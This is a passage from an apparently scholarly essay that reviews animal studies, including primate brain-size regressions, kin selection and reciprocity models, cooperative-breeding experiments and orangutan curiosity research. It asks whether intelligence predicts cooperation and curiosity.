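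Which traits predict brain size depends heavily on the data. Powell and colleagues ran the same regressions on two collections of primate data. In both, home range predicted brain size and group size did not. When they restricted both collections to the same species and used identical brain measurements, so that only the behavioural records differed, diet was the significant predictor in one collection and home range in the other. Group size appeared in the best models when they limited the analysis to the species in an older collection of brain measurements by Heinz Stephan and colleagues, which provides much of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis.

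Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, took six common predictors and ran every possible combination of them on 40 species. That makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 models for the whole brain and another 63 for the neocortex, with each predictor appearing in 32 of each set. They counted how often each one was statistically significant:

| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
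| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Age at sexual maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Even with the same 40 species, researchers who measure whole brains will tend to conclude that diet matters, while those who measure the neocortex will tend to conclude that female company does. The 32 models all reuse the same animals, so they are not independent tests. When Wartel and colleagues repeated DeCasien's analysis with different brain data, group size became significant and diet did not. With DeCasien's brain data and updated predictors, neither was significant.

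They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the claim that the human brain limits people to social groups of about 150. With more data and a correction for common descent, their estimate was 22, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.000001 to about 310 million. Extrapolating from other primates to humans, an unusual primate, evidently tells us almost nothing about group size, and extrapolating to a machine is unlikely to be more reliable.

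Grabowski and colleagues tried to do better with a model in which brain size moves gradually towards a target that depends on diet and social life. In their sample of 128 species, the best model included both diet and mating system. Body mass alone explained 80% of the variation in brain size, and the full model explained 87%. A change from mostly solitary animals to groups with several breeding males and females, without a change in diet, was associated with a roughly threefold increase in relative brain size over the 73 million years of the primate tree. Switching to leaves in such groups was associated with an estimated reduction of almost 50%, but the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate (−0.67 ± 0.54 on a log scale). Group size itself had a slightly negative effect, so their support for social explanations comes from the kind of group rather than its size.

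The steepest fall in relative brain size in their analysis came at the origin of marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys in which adults share infant care. They warn that this estimate depends on only a few species, but it suggests that relative brain size shrank in a lineage known for cooperation.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Robin Dunbar, who developed the social brain hypothesis, reanalysed 31 pairs of related primates from Stephan's collection in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). An earlier study of the same pairs had found no sign that bodies grow first and brains catch up later. Using updated dates for when the species split, and different statistics, Dunbar did find a lag. Brains then kept growing beyond the size expected for the body. This extra growth went with relying on large groups, instead of large bodies, for protection from predators,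 and it occurred only in species that ate more fruit.

On this account, predators made large groups worthwhile, large groups required larger brains, and fruit supplied the energy for those brains. Dunbar argues that researchers who found no link between brain size and group size had tested what limits brain growth when they thought they were testing what drives it. He also warns that fitting a single line through several distinct clusters of species can flatten or even reverse a slope that holds within each cluster, so pooling can hide a real relationship as well as create a false one.

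The argument is coherent, but the new evidence for it is limited. Dunbar uses Stephan's collection, in which Powell and colleagues had found unusually strong support for group size. He has a good reason for choosing it, since the brain and body weights come from the same specimens, but that doesn't make the choice of species more representative. He also identifies clusters by how far the pairs lie from a common line, and separate lines through clusters chosen this way will fit better even in random data. Powell and colleagues had agreed that researchers should separate the pressures that favour large brains from the limits on their growth, but they saw no practical way to do it with comparative data.

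Research on other animals has not settled the matter either. *Why big brains?* compared primates and carnivores. Diet appeared in all of its best models for primates, with some support for sociality as well, while the predictors for carnivores were mainly ecological. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, published in 2026, reports that result for octopuses, squid and their relatives.

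None of these regressions includes a measure of cooperation. They test explanations for why some species have larger brains, using group size or mating system to represent social life. Even if they settled that dispute, it would remain unclear whether more intelligent animals cooperate more when their circumstances are the same. Better comparative data could narrow the possibilities by showing that a correlation depends on one taxonomic family, or by ruling out a causal diagram whose predictions fail. Choosing between diagrams that predict the same correlations requires evidence about which trait changed first, or experiments that change brain size directly.

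## What predicts cooperation: kinship, shared care and repeated meetings

To explain cooperation, evolutionary biologists compare what the helper loses with what the recipient gains. If helping leaves the helper with c fewer surviving offspring and the recipient with b more, and b is larger than c, the situation is a social dilemma. Helping should then die out unless enough of the benefit goes to other helpers. Kinship and repeated meetings can each make that happen.

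### Helping relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition for kin in 1964. Take a gene that makes its carriers help whomever they are paired with, and let p be the share of the population that carries it. Relatedness, written r, is the probability, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene by descent. The gene's prospects follow in four steps:

1. A carrier's partner has the gene by descent with probability r, and otherwise has it at the ordinary rate p. The total is r + (1 − r)p.
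2. A non-carrier's partner can have the gene only in the second way, with probability (1 − r)p.
3. A carrier therefore expects b[r + (1 − r)p] − c, and a non-carrier expects b(1 − r)p.
4. The difference between them is rb − c.

The gene spreads when rb is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule. If b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed 1/3, so full siblings (r = 1/2) meet this condition but half-siblings (r = 1/4) don't. The frequency p has cancelled out, so in this simple model the condition is the same for a rare gene as for a common one.

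### Helping partners who will return

Unrelated animals can also gain by helping if they meet repeatedly, as Robert Trivers argued in 1971. A reciprocator helps at the first meeting and afterwards only if its partner helped last time. If the pair meet again with probability w after each meeting, they can expect 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) meetings in all.

Two reciprocators each earn b − c per meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. An animal that never helps gets b from a reciprocator once and nothing after that. Reciprocators do better with each other than a cheat does with them when

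(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which rearranges to w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is again 1/3. If the chance of meeting again is 1/2, a reciprocator gets 4 and a cheat gets 3. If the chance is 1/4, the reciprocator gets about 2.7 and the cheat still gets 3.

This condition explains how reciprocity persists once it is common, but not how it starts. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses c with every new partner and gets nothing back. With the same b and c, reciprocators must make up more than half the population to outperform cheats when w is 1/2, but only about 6% when w is 0.9. Family groups could provide the initial cluster of reciprocators.

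### Where intelligence could enter

Neither condition contains a term for intelligence. Animals that differ in intelligence face the same thresholds if they have the same relatives, the same gains and losses from cooperating, and the same chance of meeting again. Intelligence can still affect whether an animal is able to follow the strategy.

A reciprocator has to recognise its partner and remember what the partner did. Suppose it does both with probability m at each later meeting, and helps when it is unsure. A cheat then gains b again each time the reciprocator's memory fails, and the condition for reciprocity becomes mw > c/b. In the example, a reciprocator that remembers half the time needs a w above 2/3 instead of 1/3. If it remembers a third of the time or less, reciprocity fails however often the animals meet.

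Patience matters in the same way. If an animal values a benefit at the next meeting only a fraction d as much as the same benefit now, cooperating is worthwhile to the animal only when dmw > c/b.

Neither m nor d can exceed 1, so in this model a better brain gives no further advantage once an animal reliably remembers a few companions and can wait for a return. A better brain can also help an animal cheat by letting it recognize its last meeting with a partner, when, on this account, it has nothing to gain from helping.

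Helping kin can require even less, since an animal that feeds whatever is in its nest will usually feed relatives. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) note in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* that groups of animals that depend on helpers to raise their young consist mostly of kin, but when unrelated animals join, they often behave just like the related helpers. Helpers seem to follow a rule of helping group members, rather than estimating how closely related they are (r).

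### Fifteen primates and one apparatus

In cooperatively breeding species, group members other than the parents help raise the young. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, this system evolved many times in social insects and occurs in 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. The cooperative breeding hypothesis holds that shared care favours a readiness to help without being asked, because a helper that waited for a signal would often be too late. Once this readiness exists, it can extend beyond infants.

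Burkart and colleagues tested this against rival explanations with the group service test, in which an animal can pull food within its companions' reach but gets none itself. They ran the same test on 24 groups from 15 species: two lemurs, seven monkeys from the Americas, two macaques and four apes, including humans (kindergarten children in Zurich). Each group had five sessions with food and five without, of 70 trials each. The score was the percentage of trials in the last two food sessions in which a companion got the food. A delivery counted only if the animal that made it pulled significantly more often with food present than without it.

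They then fitted a separate phylogenetic regression for each possible predictor. The table gives the gap between each model and the best one on a standard index of fit. Researchers usually treat a gap of more than ten points as decisive.

| Predictor of food-giving | Gap, humans excluded | Gap, humans included |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care (care by anyone but the mother) | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
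| Social tolerance (how evenly the group shares food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and rejoin (a proxy for self-control) | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Of the factors compared, allomaternal care was by far the best predictor of food-giving. Among the non-human primates, brain size alone was weakly and negatively related to food-giving, and it had no significant effect in a model that also included allomaternal care. The children's score was 0.85 standard deviations from the line fitted to the other species, so they gave about as much as the human level of allomaternal care would predict.

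Who gave to whom within groups also counted against some of the rival explanations. If male bonds or joint hunting had produced the helping, male chimpanzees should have favoured other males, but they didn't. Breeding pairs of marmosets fed each other less often than expected by chance, although lion tamarin pairs did so more often.

The negative relationship between brain size and generosity does not mean that small brains make primates generous. Apart from humans, the only cooperative breeders in the sample were marmosets and tamarins. They belong to a single family, and Grabowski and colleagues estimate that its ancestors underwent the steepest fall in relative brain size in the primate tree. One evolutionary episode that combined shared care with smaller brains could therefore explain much of the relationship. Still, a strong direct effect of intelligence would produce the opposite result.

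### Marmosets at a joint task

Miss, Santharuban and colleagues (2026), in *To Merge or not*, compared children aged two to four with three kinds of monkey. Based on earlier research, they ranked humans as the most cooperative, followed by marmosets, capuchins and Tonkean macaques. Among the monkeys, the order for brain size is the reverse, from marmosets with the smallest brains to macaques with the largest.

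In the task, two partners sat side by side, each controlling one drawer. A sound indicated which drawer held the reward, and pulling the correct drawer rewarded both partners. On some trials, the sound for the left drawer came from the right or vice versa, which tempted the wrong partner to respond. The difficulty comes from co-representation, the tendency to keep a partner's task in mind as well as one's own. This tendency can help when both partners must do the same thing, but here it makes it harder to tell whose turn it is.

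Children made the most correct choices, followed by marmosets, while capuchins and macaques did worse. Marmosets often looked at each other between the sound and the response, which the other monkeys rarely did. A monkey's self-control in separate tests did not predict its success. Marmosets apparently succeeded by using a social habit that takes little brainpower.

The children's results give more support to intelligence as an explanation for cooperation. The children used mutual gaze too, but they also talked and gestured about whose turn it was, and those with better self-control were less likely to start towards the wrong side. That advantage also appeared when a child had no active partner, so self-control may have helped them handle misleading sounds rather than cooperate. Language, by contrast, plainly helps people coordinate.

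The monkey comparison involved only ten marmosets, seven capuchins and seven macaques. Both partners gained from a correct choice and neither gave anything up, so success measures coordination more than willingness to make sacrifices.

### Magpies, crows and fish

Crows and their relatives test the hypothesis better than primates do, because about 40% of corvid species breed cooperatively, and these species come from several branches of the family. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* describes group service tests on 72 birds of eight species. A bird's deliveries counted only if it landed on the food-releasing perch significantly more often in the real test than in either control condition.

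| Species | Cooperative breeder | Nests in colonies | Food delivered, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70%, 0% |
| Common raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0%, 0% |

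Overall, birds from cooperatively breeding species landed on the perch more often, an effect that came from the females. Among males, nesting in colonies predicted helping but cooperative breeding did not, possibly because males that nest close together have to tolerate their neighbours. Ravens, which matched great apes on the cylinder task, delivered much less food than the magpies did.

The magpies' behaviour looks deliberate. Horn and colleagues found that the helpers usually landed first and waited for a companion to come for the food. Another bird was already in place in only four of 97 deliveries. In a later retest, the two groups landed on the perch in 92% and 98% of trials with food, compared with 12% and 20% of trials without it.

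However, only two of the eight corvid species were definite cooperative breeders. The statistical result was unstable without the jackdaws, and the effect of cooperative breeding became marginal without the large-billed crows. Small samples could also mislead. One group of three New Caledonian crows delivered 70% of the food and a group of two delivered none, so a researcher who tested only one of these groups would have drawn a very different conclusion about the species depending on which group it was. The primate study tested only one group in 11 of its 15 species.

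Fish can also favour a partner. Satoh, Bshary and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and antisocial choices in a monogamous cichlid with biparental care*, let male convict cichlids choose between two compartments with equal amounts of food. Entering one of them also dropped food into a neighbouring tank. Males chose at random for the first two days, but from the third day they preferred the compartment that fed their mate. What they did with other neighbours depended on who was there:

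- When the neighbouring tank was empty, they chose at random.
- When it held a rival male, they mostly avoided feeding him.
- When it held an unfamiliar female and the male's own mate was out of sight, they mostly fed her.
- When it held an unfamiliar female and the mate was visible in a third tank, they mostly avoided feeding her.

The second and fourth results show that the males weren't simply attracted to the side with more food. The fish were unrelated, so kinship can't explain the choices. A male cichlid and his mate guard and feed their young together for four to six weeks, and he loses offspring if she does badly. This gives him a stake in her welfare, which can take the place of relatedness (r) in Hamilton's rule. Convict cichlids aren't cooperative breeders, since only the parents care for the young, and the males lost nothing by feeding their mates. The experiment therefore supports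 the claim that animals help those on whom their own reproduction depends, which is broader than the cooperative breeding hypothesis. It also shows that animals with small brains can discriminate between partners in this way.

### Bonobos and other awkward cases

Bonobos can help distinguish between explanations because they have large brains and a reputation for tolerance, but mothers raise their young without regular helpers. If prosocial behaviour is a by-product of selection against aggression, as the self-domestication hypothesis holds, bonobos should be generous. The cooperative breeding hypothesis predicts that they won't give much unprompted.

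*Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports on 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo. In five group service sessions of 70 trials each, the adults never delivered food to the others, and three youngsters did so eight times between them. The adults worked hard to get food for themselves, so they were not simply bored. The result favours the cooperative breeding hypothesis, but it comes from one group, and bonobos have helped each other in some other experiments.

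The same study lists results that fit the hypothesis less well. Cotton-top tamarins and meerkats breed cooperatively but have failed some tests of prosociality. Carrion crows and azure-winged magpies, the two most generous species on average in the group service comparison, have also failed some. Long-tailed macaques and capuchins, which don't breed cooperatively, have passed some. Differences between tests probably explain part of this conflict, but supporters of the hypothesis can't count every positive result as evidence and attribute every failure to the method.

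Marmoset families also differ in how readily they give food. In *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, Burkart (2015) analysed 49 common marmosets from 11 family groups and found that they gave less food in groups with more adult female helpers. A female helper may try to breed and so compete with the mother for the group's help, whereas a male helper can wait to inherit a breeding position. Male helpers with more experience of infant care gave more food, but females with more experience did not. The sample is small, and Burkart could not separate the effect of care from that of breeding strategy. Still, the animals' reproductive interests could plausibly explain why some families are more generous than others, and differences in intelligence probably do not.

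### The dispute over the hypothesis

Supporters of the cooperative breeding hypothesis have used it to explain intelligence as well as generosity, and the claim about intelligence has drawn the most criticism. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016) was a reply to Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik, who had conceded that shared care poses no special mental challenges. Burkart and van Schaik argued instead that it relaxes constraints, because helpers save the mother energy that the species may eventually use to grow larger brains.

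Thornton and colleagues reply that this account doesn't explain why the energy should go to brains rather than to larger bodies, longer lives or more offspring. Marmosets and tamarins have relatively small brains and the highest reproductive output of any primates, so they seem to have used the energy for offspring. Lack of time is unlikely to explain their small brains, because their line split from that of capuchins and their relatives some 20 million years ago, while humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago.

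They also question whether the experiments reflect natural behaviour. In the wild, adult marmosets and tamarins almost never give food to other adults. Most food passes to youngsters that beg for it or take it, often against resistance. But in Burkart's figures from captivity, food-sharing by adult marmosets peaks at 53% of the items they obtain, when infants are 10 to 16 weeks old, and in about half of these transfers the adult offers the food unprompted. Adults are therefore motivated to give food, at least to infants, but whether this motivation normally extends to other adults is still open.

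Horn and colleagues raise another objection, which is that the primate evidence comes from one family of monkeys plus humans, and both could have become prosocial for some other reason. The corvid study was partly a response to this problem, but it helps only a little because it adds just two cooperatively breeding species. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* also notes that many scholars dispute whether the term "cooperative breeder" fits humans.

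In the most recent defence, *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim about brains. They argue that shared care came before the large human brain and made it possible. Larger brains need more energy, and they also slow growth and lengthen the gaps between births. They estimate that a primate species with brains larger than about 665 cubic centimetres can't replace its dead if it breeds without helpers. Female gorillas' brains average 434 cubic centimetres, and women's average 1,213. With helpers to feed and carry the young, a mother can wean early and have her next child before the last one is independent. Dental remains suggest that early weaning and extensive shared care preceded the largest brains.

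This could explain why marmosets and humans differ. The ancestors of humans already had the large, slow-growing brains of apes when they began to share care, which removed an obstacle to evolving even larger ones. But this explains only how they could sustain a larger brain. Why a larger brain was useful still needs a separate explanation, which was Thornton and colleagues' main complaint.

### Parental feeding as a shared cause

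A broader version of the argument includes anyone who feeds the young, even the parents. A developing brain needs a constant supply of energy and, unlike other organs, suffers lasting harm from a temporary shortage. Young animals that must find their own food can't count on that supply. Parents that feed their young for months or years can provide it, which makes a large brain possible.

Parental feeding can also favour helping. De Waal argued that animals that respond to the needs of their own young already have the beginnings of a response to others' needs. Burkart and colleagues (2025) add that cooperation outside the family appears to use the same hormones as infant care, especially oxytocin. Long dependence also keeps relatives together. An older sibling that stays at home can feed its full siblings, and at r = 1/2, selection favours this help whenever the benefit is more than twice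 the cost. Living together also raises w, the chance that the same animals will meet again.

Parental feeding would then be a shared cause of larger brains and more cooperation. If it were the only link, brain size should not predict cooperation among species that feed their young to the same extent. Burkart and colleagues' primate analysis is consistent with this, because brain size had no significant effect once they included allomaternal care. But it is not a strong test, because their measure left out the mother's own contribution. Brain size was also negatively related to cooperation before they included allomaternal care, so there was no positive correlation for parental feeding to explain.

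The evidence on brains is also mixed. Thornton and colleagues cite analyses in which allomaternal care (care by anyone other than the mother) is associated with larger brains in some groups of mammals, but not in primates. They point out that these analyses include care by fathers, so ordinary two-parent care could explain the association. Among crows and their wider group of relatives, cooperative breeding dates back about 30 million years and is not associated with larger brains. Most plausibly, parental feeding makes both large brains and helping possible without guaranteeing either. As with a long youth, causation could also run partly the other way.

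### Insects and octopuses

Some animals have one of the two traits without much of the other. Worker ants and honeybees build, forage and fight for their colony, and most never reproduce. A honeybee does this with about a million neurons, against some 86 billion in a human brain. Kinship explains much of it. If a queen has mated only once, her workers are on average as closely related to her other offspring as they would be to their own. A worker that raises siblings therefore passes on as many copies of its genes as one that raises the same number of offspring, and even a small gain from working together favours helping. (Honeybee queens now mate with many males, but sterile workers probably evolved when queens mated with one.)

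Social insects show that extensive cooperation doesn't require a large brain, though intelligence could still contribute where it is available. Ants typically recognise nestmates by a shared colony odour and attack outsiders, so they would not cooperate with a stranger whose help might be useful later. Social insects' behaviour is not purely automatic, however, since honeybees learn the locations and scents of flowers and communicate directions to each other.

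Octopuses have around 500 million neurons, and in captivity they open jars and learn to solve puzzles, yet most species live alone. They largely lack the conditions for cooperation. In many species, the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch and the young drift apart in the plankton, so an octopus rarely lives among relatives. Most species live only a year or two, which leaves little time to interact repeatedly with the same partner. Octopus intelligence must have come from something other than group life, which fits the finding that ecological rather than social factors explain brain size in cephalopods.

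The octopus is a weaker example than it seems, because biologists have studied social behaviour far less in octopuses than in primates. Divers have found some species living close together and filmed octopuses hunting alongside fish. Octopuses also last shared an ancestor with vertebrates more than 500 million years ago, so a puzzle that an octopus and a monkey both solve may not measure the same ability in each. Octopuses do show, however, that problem-solving ability alone is not enough to make an animal live and work with others.

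## What predicts curiosity: lifespan, danger, diet and captivity

An animal that explores gives up time or food now for information it may be able to use later. Whether this benefits the animal depends on how long it will live to use the information and how dangerous exploring is.

Suppose an animal's usual food yields 1 unit a day. If the animal spends a day trying a new food, it gets nothing that day but has a 20% chance of getting 2 units a day from then on. Otherwise it goes back to the old food, so after the trial it can expect 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units a day. With T days left, trying the food yields an expected total of 1.2(T − 1), while ignoring it yields T. If the trial has a probability q of killing the animal, the expected total from trying falls to (1 − q) × 1.2(T − 1).

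| Days left | Risk of death from trying | Yield from the usual food | Expected yield from trying the new food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 34.8 |
| 30 | 10% | 30 | 31.3 |
| 30 | 20% | 30 | 27.8 |

If the food is safe, trying it is worthwhile once the animal has more than six days left. With 30 days left, trying it is worthwhile only if the risk of death is below about 14%. The animal is equally intelligent in every row, so two species can differ in curiosity without differing in intelligence. The animal doesn't need to calculate any of this, since selection could have given it a liking for novelty.

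A long life doesn't always favour exploration, because the calculation assumes that the discovery stays useful for the rest of the animal's life. If the new food will be around for only 30 days but the animal has 300 days left, and trying the food carries a 10% risk of death, then trying it yields 0.9 × (34.8 + 270) = 274.3, against 300 for ignoring it. The animal risks ten times as much life as one with 30 days left, for the same gain.

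### Fear of novelty in birds

Life history theory also predicts that species with long lives and slow growth will avoid risks and so fear novelty more. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) cite this prediction in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, the largest standardised comparison of fear of novelty so far, with 1,439 birds from 136 species. They measured how much longer each bird took to touch familiar food when a brightly coloured, partly shiny object a third to half the bird's size was beside the food.

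Species with broader diets were less fearful. Each additional type of food in a species' diet, out of seven, was associated with a delay about 62 seconds shorter (95% interval 13 to 109). Non-migratory species delayed about 136 seconds less than migratory ones (6 to 275), perhaps because migrants keep arriving in places whose dangers they don't know. Miller and colleagues also report that wild-type birds and species that use few habitats were more fearful. But neither effect appeared in the extra-time scores, and the printed coefficients for both in the raw-time analysis seem to show the opposite.

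Boldness in birds may lead to a varied diet rather than result from it. Miller and colleagues think the diet result supports the hypothesis that fear of new things stops a species from adding foods to its diet.

The study did not test lifespan or brain size. It included body mass, which tends to increase with lifespan, and found no effect. But large birds also have fewer predators, which should make them bolder, so the effects of lifespan and predation could have cancelled out.

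Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2012), in *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration*, found that parrot species that stay in one area, and those with broad diets, explored their surroundings more extensively. Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2004), in *Exploration of environmental changes relates to lifestyle*, had earlier tested whether resident parrots investigate changes in a familiar place sooner and more thoroughly than nomadic ones. Residents have good reason to do so because they can use what they learn about a place for years, while nomads soon leave. T in the calculation should therefore be the number of days the knowledge stays useful, which may be much less than the animal's lifespan.

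Diet is also linked to how cautious parrots are. Miller and colleagues describe a comparison of 61 species in which those that ate more insects were more afraid of novelty and those that ate more leaves were less afraid.

About 90% of the birds in the 136-species comparison lived in captivity, but the result for migrants has some support from the wild. Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues changed the natural surroundings of six closely related species and found that the migratory ones were more fearful than the residents (*Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, 2013).

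### Orangutans in forests and zoos

Captivity can greatly change how an animal responds to novelty, and the best evidence comes from orangutans. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) put unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed wild orangutans' responses. Over several months, the wild orangutans gradually came closer but avoided touching the objects, while orangutans in two zoos were attracted to them immediately.

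Wild orangutans remained reluctant even when offered honey. Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, hung a hollow log filled with local honey near wild Sumatran orangutans. In 170 trials with 23 animals, the orangutans approached the log in 64% of trials but touched it in only 8%, and in almost half of those they touched it with a tool.

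Young orangutans looked at the log for 233 seconds on average, mothers for 103 and adult males without cheek pads for 34. The young have both the most time left to use what they learn and the most to learn, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of remaining lifespan. The young also showed more signs of agitation than the adult males, which suggests that they were more curious without being less afraid. When fruit was plentiful, the orangutans looked at the log for longer but took longer to approach it. Well-fed animals presumably have more time to spare for looking, but less reason to hurry towards honey.

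Fear of novelty doesn't explain the whole difference between forest and zoo. In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) recorded about 12,000 occasions on which Sumatran orangutans explored mostly familiar objects they came across in daily life. Zoo orangutans explored more often and used 123 kinds of exploratory action, compared with 63 in the wild. Their actions were more varied even with natural objects available in both settings. In the forest, exploration fell almost to zero at around the age of eight, when young orangutans stop suckling and have to feed themselves. There was no such fall in the zoos. Zoo orangutans' free time and spare energy probably explain much of the difference, although wild orangutans also need their hands to hold on to branches.

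In the food example, captivity removes most of the drawbacks of exploring. If keepers provide the day's food whatever the animal does, and nothing in the enclosure is dangerous, trying a new food yields 1 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.4 over three days, against 3 for ignoring it, so exploring is worthwhile even for an animal with little time left.

Other individuals also affect how much an animal explores. *The reluctant innovator* (van Schaik, Burkart and colleagues, 2016) reports that young wild orangutans avoid exploring on their own and learn almost all their skills through exploration prompted by others. Zoo orangutans may seek novelty because people encourage and reward them for it, because they have more company, and because they expect to be safe. *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires* (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2017) reports more exploration in a sociable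 wild population on Sumatra than in a less sociable one on Borneo. Company could explain the difference, but the two populations belong to different species, and food is more plentiful at the Sumatran site than at most others. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2021) found that captivity also has this effect in a primate with a much smaller brain than an ape's.

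### How upbringing changes problem-solving

Wild and zoo orangutans share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so evolved differences in intelligence can't explain why they differ so much in curiosity. This difference also makes it hard to say how curious a species is. Comparing orangutans with other apes in zoos partly measures how each species responds to captivity, and the ranking might be different in the wild.

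Captivity can change problem-solving as well as curiosity. In *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, Damerius, Graber and colleagues (2017) gave 61 orangutans five tests of exploration and response to novelty, followed by problems that required self-control, causal reasoning, tool use and relearning a reversed rule. Orangutans that people had cared for, or that lived with other orangutans, were more curious. Curiosity was the only significant predictor of success on the problems. Damerius and colleagues call curiosity in orangutans an artefact of captivity, a potential that appears only under special conditions.

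In a larger study, *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017) tried to trace the steps from upbringing to success. They tested 103 captive orangutans from zoos and rehabilitation stations. An unfamiliar man stood near each animal's enclosure for a minute, and the researchers scored the animal from 0 to 14 on how close it came and how positively it reacted. Later, with nobody present, the orangutan had up to ten minutes with a box containing honey. It could use a stick to get honey from a straight channel, but needed a piece of rope for a bent one.

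Orangutans that were more interested in the man explored the box in more ways and solved more of the task. Broad categories of upbringing, such as mother-reared or hand-reared, did not predict success. Variety of exploration explained 27% of the variation in performance. Variety in exploring the channels, which held the honey, explained 36%, while variety in exploring the rest of the box explained 3%. Damerius and colleagues propose that early contact with humans makes orangutans more motivated to explore, and that the experience they gain by exploring improves their problem-solving.

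This is plausible, but the data are correlational. A quick learner might take more interest in strangers and also find the important part of a puzzle sooner. Interest in the man by itself explained only 5% of the variation in performance. The study also measured exploration and success during the same ten minutes with the same box. Some correlation was likely, because an animal has to investigate the channels before it can get the honey out.

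If the proposed sequence is right, curiosity and intelligence could correlate among individuals even if intelligence has no effect on curiosity, because curious animals would explore more and so become better at solving problems. When researchers pool wild and zoo orangutans, a safe upbringing could also produce the correlation by increasing both traits.

### Why a better learner might explore more

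There is still a good argument that intelligence increases curiosity directly. A better learner gains more from each exploration because it is more likely to notice what a new thing is good for, remember it and use the knowledge elsewhere. Suppose that a quick learner has a 40% chance of discovering how to get 2 units a day from the new food, perhaps by opening its shell, while a slow learner has a 20% chance. After the trial, the quick learner can expect 1.4 units a day and the slow learner 1.2. With 30 days left, trying the food therefore yields 40.6 units over the remaining 29 days for the quick learner and 34.8 for the slow one, if they survive. At a 20% risk of death, the quick learner still does better on average by trying the food (32.5 units against 30), while the slow learner does better by avoiding it. The argument applies to any learner, animal or artificial, that can use what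 it discovers.

The argument also implies that learning ability adds more to the value of trying new food when an animal has longer to live. With three days left, the quick learner's advantage from trying the food is only 0.4 units, and neither animal should try it. With 30 days left, the advantage is 5.8 units. If selection has worked this way, the link between intelligence and curiosity should be strongest in safe, long-lived species whose knowledge stays useful.

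Some evidence is consistent with intelligence directly increasing curiosity. Laumer and colleagues cite research in which great apes explored objects most, followed by monkeys from Africa and Asia, monkeys from the Americas, and then lemurs and their relatives. They also cite studies of birds and mammals in which individuals that explored more were better at solving problems. But great apes have longer lives as well as larger brains than most other primates, so lifespan could explain why they explore more. Individuals that explore more may also solve problems better because they have had more practice.

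Intelligence can also reduce independent exploration. An animal that learns by watching can eat its usual food for a day while a companion tries the new one. In the original example, it would expect 1 + 1.2 × 29 = 35.8 over 30 days with no risk, which is better than if it tried the new food first. This may help explain why wild orangutans are so cautious despite being excellent learners. Schuppli and colleagues mention the related puzzle that large repertoires of innovations often occur in slow-developing species that are very wary of novelty. One proposed solution is that these animals overcome their fear when experienced companions show them what is safe.

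### Separating learning ability from long life and safety

A direct effect of learning ability would leave different traces from a shared effect of long life and safety:

- Among species with similar lifespans, predators and upbringing, better learners should explore more if learning ability has a direct effect. If long life and safety explain the whole correlation, it should disappear in this comparison. Researchers would need to measure learning with familiar materials, so that fear of the apparatus didn't lower the scores.
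- Making an enclosure safer should increase exploration if danger matters, even before the animals have had time to become better at solving problems. This would demonstrate an effect of safety, but would not rule out an additional effect of learning ability.
- If better learners explore because they gain more information, they should show a particular preference for objects they can learn something from. Safety should make animals more willing to approach simple and complex objects alike.
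- In young animals raised under the same conditions, early learning scores should predict later exploration if learning ability comes first. If exploration comes first, early exploration should predict later improvements in learning.

Adding lifespan and brain size to the data on 136 bird species would be an easy first step, and Miller and colleagues recommend that future studies examine lifespan and the brain. But their data concern fear rather than curiosity, and statistical adjustment may not separate the effects of lifespan, diet and brain size. The most direct test is to change learning ability while keeping the animals' lifespan, safety and upbringing the same.

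## Cases in which intelligence itself was varied

Changing intelligence directly in an experiment can distinguish between explanations that no comparison of species can. In the earlier example of 100 invented species, 68% of the large-brained species cooperate but only 32% of the small-brained ones do. Suppose a researcher could give large brains to the 50 small-brained species and then wait. If group life causes both large brains and cooperation, the share of them that cooperate will stay at 32%, because their way of life hasn't changed. If large brains lead species to form groups, and group life then leads them to cooperate, the share will rise to 68%.

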